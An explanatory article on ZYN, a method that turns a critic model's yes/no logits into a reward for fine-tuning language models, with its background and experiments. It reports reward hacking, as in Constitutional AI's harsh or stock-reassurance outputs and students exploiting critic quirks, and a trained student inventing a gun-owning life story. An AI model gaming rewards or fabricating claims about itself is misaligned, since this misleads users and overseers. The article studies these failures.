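# ZYN: reward models built from yes/no questions to a language model

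## Rewards from human and AI feedback before ZYN

ZYN, short for Zero-Shot Reward Models with Yes-No Questions, fine-tunes a language model towards a quality that the user describes in a question. A second language model reads each text the first one writes and answers a question such as "Is this movie review positive?". The probability of "yes" relative to "no" is the score that training tries to raise. "Zero-shot" means that the second model works from the written question alone, without examples or task-specific training. Víctor Gallego, of Komorebi AI Technologies, introduced the method in *ZYN*, a preprint he posted in August 2023 and revised that December, adding "for RLAIF" to the title. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a family of methods in which a language model supplies judgments that developers had previously paid people for.

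Most parts of ZYN existed before August 2023. Gallego's contribution was largely to omit parts of an established procedure, so this section describes that procedure first.

### Reinforcement learning on text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every possible next token. Ordinary training adjusts those probabilities so that the model imitates existing text. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts them using scores for the model's own responses. The language model in training, called the student model, writes a response to a prompt. A reward model, meaning any function that gives a text a number, scores the response. An update to the student's parameters then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the simplest form of this update as ordinary training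 on the student's own responses, with each response weighted by its reward.

Most of the work that led to ZYN uses a more conservative update, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO is designed to keep one batch of scored samples from changing a model too much. It divides a token's probability under the updated model by its probability before the update, then clips this ratio to the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a token from a successful response by more than 20% brings no further gain in the objective. The objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values, so it is a pessimistic estimate of the improvement.

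Clipping limits each step but not the sum of thousands of steps. A student can still drift a long way, and it will drift towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including text that no reader would want. The usual remedy is a penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained on the modified reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

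where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the student and ρ the original model. The constant β sets the price of drift. A response that the student now writes 7.4 times as often as the original model did costs about 2β, since the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2. Averaged over the student's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

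The penalty keeps the student's writing varied and close to the kind of text that the reward model can score meaningfully. In some of Ziegler and colleagues' tasks, people judged only the style of a passage, so the penalty also served to keep it coherent and on topic. A looser limit led to higher reward but less natural text.

Ziegler and colleagues also tested a forerunner of ZYN's reward, four years before ZYN. In a controlled test, they trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used its log odds that a text was positive (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to that of "negative") as the reward for training a language model with PPO. The classifier needed labelled reviews, however, and human judges preferred a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to the classifier-trained model 77% of the time.

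### Learning a reward from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains its reward model on people's judgments. Labellers usually pick the best of several responses rather than score each one, because Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. Tests on synthetic tasks also showed that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparisons are still noisy. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

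PPO needs a number for each response, not a list of winners and losers. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose A about four times in five. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. It is 0.20 if the labeller chose A and 1.70 if the labeller chose B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss over all the comparisons. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 82%. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and developers have to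 fix it by convention.

The best-known application before ChatGPT was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example responses for supervised training and then ranked four to nine model responses per prompt, with a ranking of nine giving 36 pairs. They trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on comparisons covering 33,000 prompts, then trained the language model using PPO with a drift penalty at each token. Labellers preferred the responses of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

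In a separate test, the reward model behind this result predicted the choices of the labellers who had trained it 72.4% of the time. Those labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

InstructGPT's reward model takes one prompt and one response and outputs one number. Comparisons are used only to train the reward model. During PPO, it scores each response by itself (pointwise). This matters for ZYN because the comparisons were there for human judges, who needed them, and a different kind of judge might not need them.

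### Language models as labellers

Collecting tens of thousands of human comparisons is expensive, and a developer who changes the objective may have to collect them again. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic kept human judgments of helpfulness but took all their judgments of harmlessness from a language model, which they steered with 16 written principles. They first had the model they were training criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, then trained it on the rewritten versions.

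The student wrote two responses to a prompt meant to provoke harmful output. A separate "feedback model" then received a few worked examples, followed by the conversation, one of the principles drawn at random, and the two responses as options (A) and (B). Bai and colleagues computed the probability that the feedback model gave to each option and normalized the two to sum to one. If (A) had a probability of 0.30 and (B) of 0.10, with the rest spread over other continuations, the label would be 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. A preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons, learned from 182,831 such labels on harmlessness mixed with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. The reinforcement learning then ran exactly as in RLHF.

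Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than plain ones and zeros, which they attributed to calibration. When the feedback model gave an option a probability of 0.75, that option was the better one roughly three times in four. This is encouraging for ZYN, which also computes a reward from the probabilities of two possible answers, although the evidence concerns choices between two responses and ZYN judges one response at a time. The calibration was also fragile. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, it usually stated its choice in the reasoning, which pushed the probabilities to nearly 0 or 1. The researchers then had to clamp them to between 40% and 60% to get good behaviour.

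Crowdworkers rated the finished assistant as more harmless than assistants that Anthropic had trained with human labels. But with too much training, it became harsh or added stock reassurance ("you are valid, valued, and cared for") to its answers to most hostile prompts. This is an example of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not.

In *RLCD* (July 2023), published a month before ZYN, Yang, Klein and colleagues pointed out a different weakness. In RLAIF, the model being trained writes both responses to the same prompt, so the two are often about equally good and the label is mostly noise. In one example, a user wants to make a damaging claim about someone. Both responses went along with the plan, yet the labelling model, LLaMA-7B, gave them probabilities of 0.422 and 0.577 of being the better one.

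Reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation decides which of two responses to label as preferred before generating either one. It makes two versions of each prompt that differ as little as possible, for instance only in whether a note in brackets asks for a harmless or a harmful response. The response to the "harmless" version is labeled as preferred, whatever it contains. The method trains a preference model on these pairs, then runs PPO.

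Human raters compared the results on a scale where the two sides' scores sum to nine. With LLaMA-7B producing the training pairs, the new method beat RLAIF on harmlessness by 5.62 to 3.38. With the larger LLaMA-30B, the margin shrank to 4.71 against 4.29. Yang and colleagues had to reconstruct RLAIF themselves because Anthropic had not released its code or models. The smaller margin with a larger labelling model suggests that much of the trouble with AI labels came from weak judges. ZYN relies on its judge even more directly, so it should also be sensitive to the judge's strength.

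### A prompted model as the reward function

Both of these methods still train a preference model. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, March 2023), from Stanford University and DeepMind, showed that reinforcement learning agents can be trained without such a model, at least in small games, by using GPT-3 itself as the reward function.

Their prompt had four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective (given as examples or a plain description), a text description of what the agent had just done, and a question asking whether this satisfied the objective. GPT-3 answered in text, and a hand-written parser converted the answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

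Their hardest test was a negotiation in which an agent bargains with a fixed partner over books, hats and balls. The user conveys a desired style, such as stubborn or competitive, through three example negotiations, each with a yes-or-no verdict and a short explanation. Agents trained on the answers of GPT-3, prompted with these examples, negotiated in the intended style with an average accuracy of 0.80. Accuracy was 0.33 for agents whose reward came from a small supervised model trained on the same examples, and 0.84 for agents trained on the true reward.

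The zero-shot test by Kwon and colleagues is closer to ZYN. For simple two-player games, they gave GPT-3 no examples and only named an objective, such as equal payoffs or the greatest total welfare. Agents trained on GPT-3's labels reached an accuracy of 0.88, against 0.54 when the prompt left out the objective. The labels were fully correct only 61% of the time, but the agents could do better because a game may have several correct outcomes and an agent needs to learn just one. Label errors would probably do more harm in an open-ended task like writing.

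A reward that can only be 1 or 0 is coarse. Two film reviews that both earn a "no" get the same reward, even if one came close to a "yes", so the student gets no signal about how to improve. Kwon and colleagues listed this as a limitation and planned to try using the likelihoods that a language model gives to each word as a graded reward.

ZYN's reward is of that kind. Gallego does not cite their paper and may well have reached the idea independently, since the *ZYN* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the creation of his code repository to 3 March 2023. By August 2023, others had already used a prompted language model as a reward function and normalized the probabilities of two answers. ZYN's new contribution was the way it combined existing methods. Gallego took an existing instruction-tuned model (a language model further trained to follow instructions in ordinary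 language), drew a graded score from its "yes" and "no", and used that score to fine-tune the free-form writing of another language model.

### The two steps that ZYN removes

Gallego compares ZYN with Constitutional AI's version of RLAIF and with Yang and colleagues' contrasting prompts, and claims that ZYN avoids two steps used in both. ZYN does not compare pairs of texts, because the critic, his name for the model that answers the question, scores each text by itself. It also does not train a preference model, because the critic's answer goes straight to PPO as the reward. Later researchers call this arrangement direct-RLAIF.

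ZYN mainly saves developers preparation work. Anthropic's researchers had to generate and label 182,831 pairs before their preference model could learn about harmlessness, whereas a ZYN user writes a question and can start PPO at once. To change the objective, the user changes the question. The drawback is that a preference model learns from many labels and can average out some of the noise in them, while under ZYN the critic's error on each misjudged text goes directly into the student's training.

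## How a yes/no answer becomes a reward

Suppose the student model has written a short film review: "The middle drags, but the two leads are a joy to watch." To score it, Gallego puts it in a template with three labels. "Text:" comes before the review, "Question:" comes before "Is this movie review positive?", and "Response:" comes at the end of the prompt, where an answer would begin.

### One pass through the critic

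The critic, a version of Google's Flan-T5 in most of Gallego's experiments, takes this prompt as input and gives every token in its vocabulary a logit. A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability. Gallego's code uses only the logits for "Yes" and "No". Suppose they are 2 and 1, respectively.

This takes little compute because the critic scores a text in one pass through its network, without generating any text. Writing out a verdict would take a further pass for each new token. PPO needs a score for every text the student produces, so the saving is repeated each time.

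The logits can also give more accurate judgments than the written answer. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models of four sizes judge whether a response met a criterion, and compared the results with GPT-4o's labels. On general questions, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) had an accuracy of 0.37 when it wrote its verdict and 0.58 when the researchers compared its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.89 and 0.91. On science questions, both methods did badly with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, scoring about 0.45 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. A small classifier trained on the same model's internal activations scored 0.84, so the activations evidently contained useful information about the answer that neither method captured.

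Reading two logits also forces an answer. If "The" had a logit of 9, the critic would have begun its reply with that token, perhaps to give a qualified opinion, but the reward would be the same. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) calls this a "forced read". Gallego's code also counts only one token for each answer. The similar score in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) sums the probabilities of all tokens that can express each verdict, which is safer with a critic that might give "yes" a higher probability than "Yes".

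The method needs a critic whose token scores the user can see. Any downloaded model provides them, but OpenAI's interface to gpt-3.5-turbo did not when Gallego wanted to use it as an evaluator. Log-probabilities are enough, because the difference between two of them equals the difference between the two logits. *Auditing the Judge* mentions a commercial interface that returns log-probabilities for only the top 20 tokens, which is sufficient if both answers are among them. Models that reason before answering are harder to use. A developer who posted about *GPT-5.1/5.2* on OpenAI's forum had to switch reasoning off to get log-probabilities.

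### From two logits to one number

The simplest reward is the "Yes" logit itself:

r = v_Yes

Gallego tried this in preliminary experiments and found that the student soon collapsed. Training to raise "Yes" also raised closely related tokens such as "No", and the critic's guidance was lost. He gives no figures, but an example shows how this could happen. Suppose the student produces an odd phrasing that raises the "Yes" logit from 2 to 6 and the "No" logit from 1 to 5. The reward, which is the "Yes" logit, triples, but the gap between the two logits is still 1.

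Converting the logit into an ordinary probability would only partly solve this. It would cancel a shift common to every logit in the vocabulary, but not one common to "Yes" and "No" alone. If "Yes" began with 5% of the total probability and "No" with 1.8%, adding 4 to both logits would raise them to about 59% and 22%. *TOPReward* (2026), a method for scoring videos of robots at work, uses a score of this kind, the log-probability of the single answer "True".

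A single-answer score can still work well on texts that nobody is optimising. Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Yes and No*, used language models to rank search results and found that the likelihood of the top label alone ("Highly Relevant") did as well as a score based on all three labels. The documents they ranked were fixed, whereas a student model changes in response to its scores.

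Gallego's remedy was to set "Yes" against "No":

p = exp(v_Yes) / [exp(v_Yes) + exp(v_No)]

For the film review this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. With logits of 6 and 5 it is 403 / (403 + 148), also 0.73. The student can now raise its reward only by widening the gap between the logits of the two answers.

His next version replaces the probability with its log-odds:

r = log [p / (1 − p)]

The log-odds simplify to the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit, here 2 − 1 = 1. Since 1 − p is the same fraction as p but with exp(v_No) on top, the denominators cancel when we divide p by 1 − p, which leaves exp(v_Yes) / exp(v_No). The logarithm of that is v_Yes − v_No.

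The last version for a single question keeps the probability but shifts and stretches it:

r = k_s (p − k_c)

With k_s = 10 and k_c = 0.5, the values Gallego used for film-review sentiment, the example review gets a reward of 10 × (0.73 − 0.5), or 2.3. A review with a critic score below 0.5 now gets a negative reward.

| "Yes" logit minus "No" logit (log-odds) | Probability | Scaled probability (k_s = 10, k_c = 0.5) |
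|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | −4.82 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 3.81 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 4.82 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 4.98 |

### Choosing between the probability and the log-odds

For a single question, the probability, its log-odds and its scaled form all rank texts identically, because each rises as the gap between the logits grows. A user who only wants to pick the best of several finished texts can therefore use any of the three. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues more generally that a reward used this way has to order texts correctly but need not be a calibrated probability. PPO, however, responds to the size of rewards as well as their order.

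Widening the gap from 0 to 2 raises the probability by 0.38, but widening it from 4 to 6 raises it by less than 0.02. The log-odds grow by 2 in both cases. A student trained on the probability therefore gains little reward for improving a text that the critic already scores highly. It also learns little from texts with very low scores, because the probability curve is flat at both ends. Training on the log-odds avoids both problems, but the reward then has no upper limit.

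A log-odds reward can strongly favor one text over another that is almost as good. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) calculates the ideal end point of training with this reward when the drift penalty β is 1. If two texts are equally likely at the start and have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 of being good, the second ends up ten times as likely as the first, although a reader would hardly notice the difference and the reward model probably cannot detect it reliably. With Gallego's scaled probability, the factor is about 1.09.

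The calculation also shows that multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect at the ideal end point as dividing β by ten, so k_s is partly a second control on drift. Subtracting k_c doesn't change that end point, because it lowers every text's reward equally. It is meant to keep rewards near zero during training, which Gallego hoped would make PPO more stable.

Experiments in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) support using a bounded reward. Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO on several transformations of the same learned reward. With the raw, unbounded reward, the trained model beat its starting point on only 0.1% of prompts in AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of instruction-following, after correction for length. Passing the reward through a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that also turns ZYN's logit gap into a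 probability, raised this to 70.8%. They argue that very large rewards are hard for PPO to predict, which leads to erratic updates.

They subtracted the reward of a reference response to the same prompt before applying the sigmoid, so training began on the steepest part of the curve. In ZYN, Gallego subtracts k_c after applying the sigmoid, so the steepest part stays where the critic is evenly split. If the student's early texts all get a gap of −4, training starts on the flat bottom of the curve, whatever the value of k_c.

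For rewards of this type, Wang and colleagues recommend a different compromise, the logarithm of the probability, which levels off for good texts but stays steep for bad ones. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, a centred version of that formula reached only 47.6%. Neither result shows which formula is best for ZYN, because their reward model learned from comparisons and ZYN's critic did not. Gallego advises choosing a formula for each task by trial.

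A reward that flattens out near its maximum may also harm training. In Xie and colleagues' training runs, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge produced a better student than an 8-billion-parameter one (a final score of 0.64 against 0.51), even though the larger judge was more accurate on fixed texts. They suggest this may be because the larger judge's probabilities bunched at the extremes, leaving too little variation between responses for the student to learn from. Those judges were classifiers trained on internal activations, but ZYN's probability can bunch in the same way.

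### Averaging several questions

Gallego's final formula combines K questions:

r = w_1 f(o, q_1) + … + w_K f(o, q_K)

Here o is the text, f is any of the single-question rewards, and the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. Combining questions is meant to stop the student from exploiting the quirks of a single one. Suppose the film review scores 0.73 for being positive, and the critic gives a probability of 0.20 that it is too repetitive. The second question then contributes 1 − 0.20, or 0.80, and with equal weights the reward is about 0.77.

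An average lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. For example, a gushing review that repeats itself might score 0.98 for positivity and 0.30 for lack of repetition, while a plainer one scores 0.62 for each. The gushing review has the higher average, 0.64 to 0.62. Averaging log-odds instead widens its lead, to 1.52 against 0.49, because a near-certain "Yes" has large log-odds.

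Wang and colleagues solve this by adding the logarithms of the probabilities, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities. The plainer review then scores higher, with 0.38 against 0.29. If the judgments are independent, the product is the probability that a text passes on every question, which is usually closer to what a user with several requirements wants.

### Two answers, not two texts

Gallego writes that his probability "can be interpreted as a Bradley-Terry preference model". The algebra is right, since the formula has the same form as the one in RLHF, but ZYN compares the scores of two answers about one text rather than the scores of two texts. Gallego suggests that this makes the score more robust, but the passage in the preprint then breaks off with a drafting note, "(explain better)".

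Using the formula does not make a reward robust. In RLHF, it reflects preferences only because developers fit the scores to people's choices. If ZYN's log-odds for two reviews were 4 and 6, the same formula would give a probability of 0.88 that the second is better. But the critic does not compare the two reviews, and nobody has trained it so that differences in log-odds match readers' preferences.

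Using yes/no answers gives ZYN's log-odds a natural zero, where the critic assigns "Yes" and "No" equal probability, so it is reasonable to apply a sigmoid to them directly. By contrast, the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, and Wang and colleagues warn that applying a nonlinear function to such scores is meaningless without first choosing a reference point.

### Confidence and degree

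ZYN treats the critic's probability that a text has the desired quality as the amount of that quality in the text, but the two can differ. A good critic might give both "A pleasant enough film" and "the best film of the decade" a 0.99 probability of being positive, because both are clearly positive, even though the second is much more so. A mixed review might get 0.60 because it is mildly positive, or because the critic handles its irony poorly.

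Zhuang and colleagues used ZYN's probability formula to score whether documents were relevant to a search query. With only two labels, "Relevant" and "Not Relevant", many documents scored close to 1 even though a scale from 0 to 4 could separate them. Adding a middle label, "Somewhat Relevant", raised average ranking quality over eight datasets from 0.479 to 0.499 on a measure with a maximum of 1, and the 0-to-4 scale reached 0.502. Finer scales brought no further gain, and results got worse with ten or more levels.

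Their graded score is easy to adapt to ZYN. It multiplies each label's probability by the label's value and adds the results. If a critic gives probabilities of 0.1 to "not positive" (value 0), 0.6 to "somewhat positive" (1) and 0.3 to "highly positive" (2), the score is 1.2. With only "No" at 0 and "Yes" at 1, the score is Gallego's probability of "Yes".

*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) proves a related result for judges that report only pass or fail. A student's underlying scores can move away from the pass mark or towards it without changing any verdict, so nobody could detect the change from the verdicts alone. Cole recommends using at least three grades. ZYN's probability is finer than a pass/fail verdict, but this advantage shrinks as the values approach 0 and 1.

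High confidence is not good evidence that an answer is correct. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examined yes-or-no relevance judgments and found that every model's average confidence was above 95%, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Bai and colleagues found better calibration when their model chose between two responses. A student trained by such an overconfident critic would get nearly full reward for some outputs that the critic misjudged.

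### Questions that do not fit the text

Some questions have no sensible answer, such as "Is the reviewer's opinion of the soundtrack favourable?" when the review never mentions music. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" must still add up to 1, so the critic's slight tendency towards one answer decides the reward. Gallego suggested adding neutral answers such as "Unsure" to estimate the critic's uncertainty, but left this to future work.

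Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, had Llama3-70B-Instruct check responses against 100 safety rules. They first asked it for a score between 0 and 1, but it returned almost nothing except 0, 0.5 and 1. Switching to the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave finer scores, but these fluctuated whenever a rule had nothing to do with the conversation, such as a rule on animal protection applied to a question about cybercrime.

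They added a third answer, "Irrelevant", and changed the score to P(Yes) − P(No), which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose "Irrelevant" has a probability of 0.97, "Yes" 0.02 and "No" 0.01. A calculation using only "Yes" and "No" would give a score of 0.67, or 0.33 if their probabilities were swapped. The new score would be 0.01 or −0.01. Subtracting P(No) is necessary because P(Yes) alone would be close to 0 for both an irrelevant rule and a broken one. With the subtraction, an irrelevant rule scores about 0 and a clearly broken one about −1.

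This mattered to Li and colleagues because they were looking for the five rules on which two responses differed most, and random fluctuation on an irrelevant rule could be mistaken for a real difference. They report that the third answer made the ratings more robust, though their ablation tests varied which rules they used and how many, not the set of answers. They also used the ratings to label pairs of responses for a preference model. If the same score were used directly as a reward for PPO, it would create a new problem, because a student that keeps getting −1 for negative remarks about the soundtrack could raise its reward to 0 by no longer mentioning it.

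## What the ZYN experiments found

Gallego fine-tuned small language models in five experiments. In a sixth, he used yes/no questions to sort a batch of finished texts without training a model. All six experiments ran on one to four V100 graphics cards with 32 GB of memory each.

PPO is designed to raise the critic's score, so a higher score mainly shows that the optimisation worked. Checking whether the texts improved requires a second judge. The table gives the results of the five fine-tuning experiments and marks which ones used a second judge.

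| Experiment | Student | Average score (0 to 1) | Before | After | Check by anything other than the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: sentiment | GPT-2 | Positive, by a separate classifier | 0.59 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Film reviews: sentiment | GPT-Neo-1.3B | Positive, by a separate classifier | 0.61 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Film reviews: other attributes | Review generator | Has the attribute, by the critic | 0.41 | 0.64 | GPT-3.5, but only of the critic's ranking |
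| Toxicity | GPT-Neo-1.3B | Not toxic, by the critic | 0.27 | 0.50 | Yes, two classifiers |
| Toxicity | Pythia-410M | Not toxic, by the critic | 0.29 | 0.74 | Yes, two classifiers |
| Gun opinions: towards "against" | GPT-Neo-2.7B | Against guns, by the critic | 0.39 | 0.72 | No |
| Gun opinions: towards "for" | GPT-Neo-2.7B | Against guns, by the critic | 0.39 | 0.14 | No |
| Image prompts | distil-GPT-2 | Has the attribute, by the critic | 0.51 | 0.71 | No |

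### Positive film reviews

In the sentiment experiment, a Flan-T5 critic judged whether each review was positive and whether it was too repetitive. A "No" to the question about repetition raised the student's reward. A sentiment classifier not used in training then scored the reviews, and the average score rose to 0.99 for both students.

This is Gallego's most convincing result. A classifier the students never trained against also rated their reviews as positive, so they cannot simply have learned the quirks of Flan-T5. But the classifier measures only sentiment, so it can give a high score to a barely readable review. In a sample run that Gallego published with his code, the critic's average probability of "positive" rose from 0.506 to 0.895. One review from the trained student praises "lovedly human ones and loved characters from the comic book world" and scores 0.983. The untrained student's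 reviews were no more coherent, so training did not cause the nonsense, but the reward did little to discourage it.

The student improved far less on the question about repetition than on the one about positivity. Gallego's published code averages the rewards for the two questions, so the average score for "not too repetitive" is twice the average combined score minus the average positivity score. For GPT-2, this rose from about 0.55 before training to 0.67 after. If the critic's probabilities were accurate, about a third of the trained student's reviews would still be too repetitive. Because the rewards are averaged, a large gain in positivity can raise the combined score even when repetition improves little.

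### Other attributes of film reviews

Gallego next trained students towards less obvious attributes, such as sounding professional. The critic's mean score rose from 0.41 to 0.64. He also had GPT-3.5 rate reviews for the same attributes, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.53 to 0.69 with the critic's scores.

That correlation shows that the two models rank reviews in a broadly similar order, but not that training improved the reviews. For example, GPT-3.5 might rate four reviews 2, 3, 4 and 5 before training and four new ones the same afterwards, while the critic's scores rise from 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The critic's average score would rise by 0.4 and GPT-3.5's average rating would not change. Yet the rank correlation would be 1 within each set of four and 0.49 over all eight reviews, not far below Gallego's lowest figure. Comparing GPT-3.5's average rating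 before and after training would have measured any gain directly.

One pair of samples suggests that the students may have learned something slightly different from the quality named in the question. For "sound professional", the original model's text rambles about bare knuckles and teeth and scores 0.32. The trained student's text scores 0.96. It is at least about a film, which it calls "beautiful and well constructed and well done", but it also mentions "quite a deal of skill development" and reads more like an enthusiastic amateur than a professional critic. A single sample proves little, but the positive sentiment classifier used earlier would also have given this text a high score.

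The wording around the question also matters. For a similar task, Gallego's code instructs its critic, a fine-tuned version of Flan-T5 called D5, to answer "No" when uncertain. This should lower the reward for doubtful cases, so the student has to make the attribute obvious.

### Toxicity and the critic's calibration

In the toxicity experiment, the critic answered the question "Does this text contain toxic speech?" The students were GPT-Neo-1.3B and Pythia-410M. Two hate-speech classifiers, one general and one specialised, provided an outside check. The table gives each classifier's mean score and, in brackets, the share of texts it flagged as hate speech.

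| Student | Critic's score | General classifier | Specialised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B, original | 0.27 | 0.08 (6%) | 0.10 (5%) |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B, trained | 0.50 | 0.05 (5%) | 0.03 (0%) |
| Pythia-410M, original | 0.29 | 0.13 (11%) | 0.07 (0%) |
| Pythia-410M, trained | 0.74 | 0.02 (2%) | 0.02 (0%) |

Both classifiers' mean scores fell for both students, which is evidence that the reward worked in the intended direction. The size of the effect is less certain. The general classifier flagged almost as many of GPT-Neo's texts after training as before. Before training, the general classifier also scored Pythia as worse than GPT-Neo, while the specialised one scored GPT-Neo as worse.

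Both classifiers measure something slightly different from what the critic's question covers. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) built the general one in *Learning from the Worst* by having annotators write texts to fool a classifier, retraining it on those texts, and repeating the process. They defined hate as abuse aimed at group characteristics such as religion or gender, which excludes much ordinary rudeness. The other, Cardiff NLP's *Twitter-roBERTa-base for Hate Speech Detection*, specialises in hate speech against women and immigrants. In a worked example in its documentation, the message "Good night" gets a hate score of 0.083. GPT-Neo's original average of 0.10 was therefore close to the score of a harmless greeting and had little room to fall.

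Gallego labels the critic's figure only as a reward score, but it must be the probability of "No", because the question asks whether a text is toxic and the score rose while both hate-speech measures fell. If the reward had been the probability of "Yes", PPO would have trained the students to write more toxic text.

The critic gave the original GPT-Neo texts an average probability of 0.73 of being toxic. If the critic were well calibrated, nearly three in four of those texts would be toxic. The classifiers' averages for hate speech were 8% and 10%. Even after training, the critic's average for GPT-Neo was 0.50.

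Part of the gap may come from the definitions. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) counts a text as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave a discussion. A string of swear words can meet that definition without being hate speech. Still, the texts would have to be very unpleasant for 73% to be toxic and fewer than one in ten hateful, so it seems likelier that the critic leans strongly towards answering "Yes".

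Language models often lean towards one answer to yes/no questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models answering in English tended towards "no", whether or not that meant agreeing. Flan-T5 seems to have leaned towards "yes" on this question. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that the direction depends on the model, and suggests that calibration can often remove the bias.

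One known correction starts by giving the model an input with no content to see which answer it is biased towards. For ZYN, the user could put a blank text in the template and subtract its log-odds from those of every real text. If the critic gave the blank text a 0.80 probability of being toxic, a real text with a probability of 0.73 would have a corrected probability of 0.40. Gallego's published reward function makes no adjustment of this kind.

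A biased critic can still train a student well if the bias is the same for every text. For example, if two texts have correct log-odds of being toxic of −3 and −1, a critic that adds 3 to both gives 0 and 2, and the milder text still gets the higher reward. With a log-odds reward, the difference between the two rewards is also unchanged, so the bias doesn't affect the ideal end point of training.

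Gallego's probability reward is more sensitive to the bias. Without the bias, the two texts would have "No" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.73. With it, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.12, so the difference grows from 0.22 to 0.38 and the student gets a stronger signal. For two very toxic texts, with correct log-odds of 3 and 5, the same bias shrinks the difference from 0.04 to 0.002. The bias may therefore have helped with mildly toxic texts and hidden progress on the most toxic ones.

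This reasoning fails if the bias depends on what the text is about. Welbl and colleagues used several methods to make a language model less toxic and measured the results with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. After their strictest filtering of the training data, 30.2% of the texts that still scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay", and texts with such mentions of identity were disproportionately likely to be false alarms. The filtering also made the model worse at predicting text about marginalised groups. If a ZYN critic made similar mistakes, the student would learn to avoid certain subjects while its toxicity scores looked excellent.

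Welbl and colleagues also collected human ratings. Across their methods, the average human rating and the average classifier score generally fell together, so the falls in Gallego's experiment probably reflect some real improvement. But after the strongest interventions, most of the texts that the classifier rated as very likely toxic were false positives. Welbl and colleagues also doubted that lowering already low scores further would make much difference to readers, and GPT-Neo's score was already low when it fell from 0.08 to 0.05.

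### Opinions about guns

Gallego then used the same reward to train one model in opposite directions. GPT-Neo-2.7B answered questions about guns, and Flan-T5-XL judged each answer with the question "Is the AI against guns?" One training run rewarded a "Yes", and the other reversed the sign of the reward. The average probability of being against guns began at 0.39, then rose to 0.72 in the first run and fell to 0.14 in the second.

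Gallego took the 20 questions from OpinionQA, a dataset built from opinion surveys, and used 17 for training and three for evaluation. Most of the training questions ask about habits and experience, such as whether the respondent has ever fired a gun or listens to podcasts about guns. The evaluation questions ask about beliefs and wishes, such as whether every citizen should have a gun. If the critic's scores are right, the students carried a general attitude over from one kind of question to the other instead of just repeating trained answers.

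Three questions are too few to show how reliable this is, and only the critic scored the answers. Some of its scores are debatable. When asked about owning a gun for self-defence, the original model wrote that "we need a gun" but that "it's not as simple as it sounds". The critic gave this hesitant answer a 0.05 probability of being against guns, nearly as low as the 0.03 it gave an answer from the student trained to favour them.

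Another side effect was that this student invented a life story. The prompt asked for an honest answer, but the student wrote that it had been "a gun owner for 29 years". The reward doesn't penalise such inventions, and a claim to have owned guns for decades easily makes an answer sound in favour of them.

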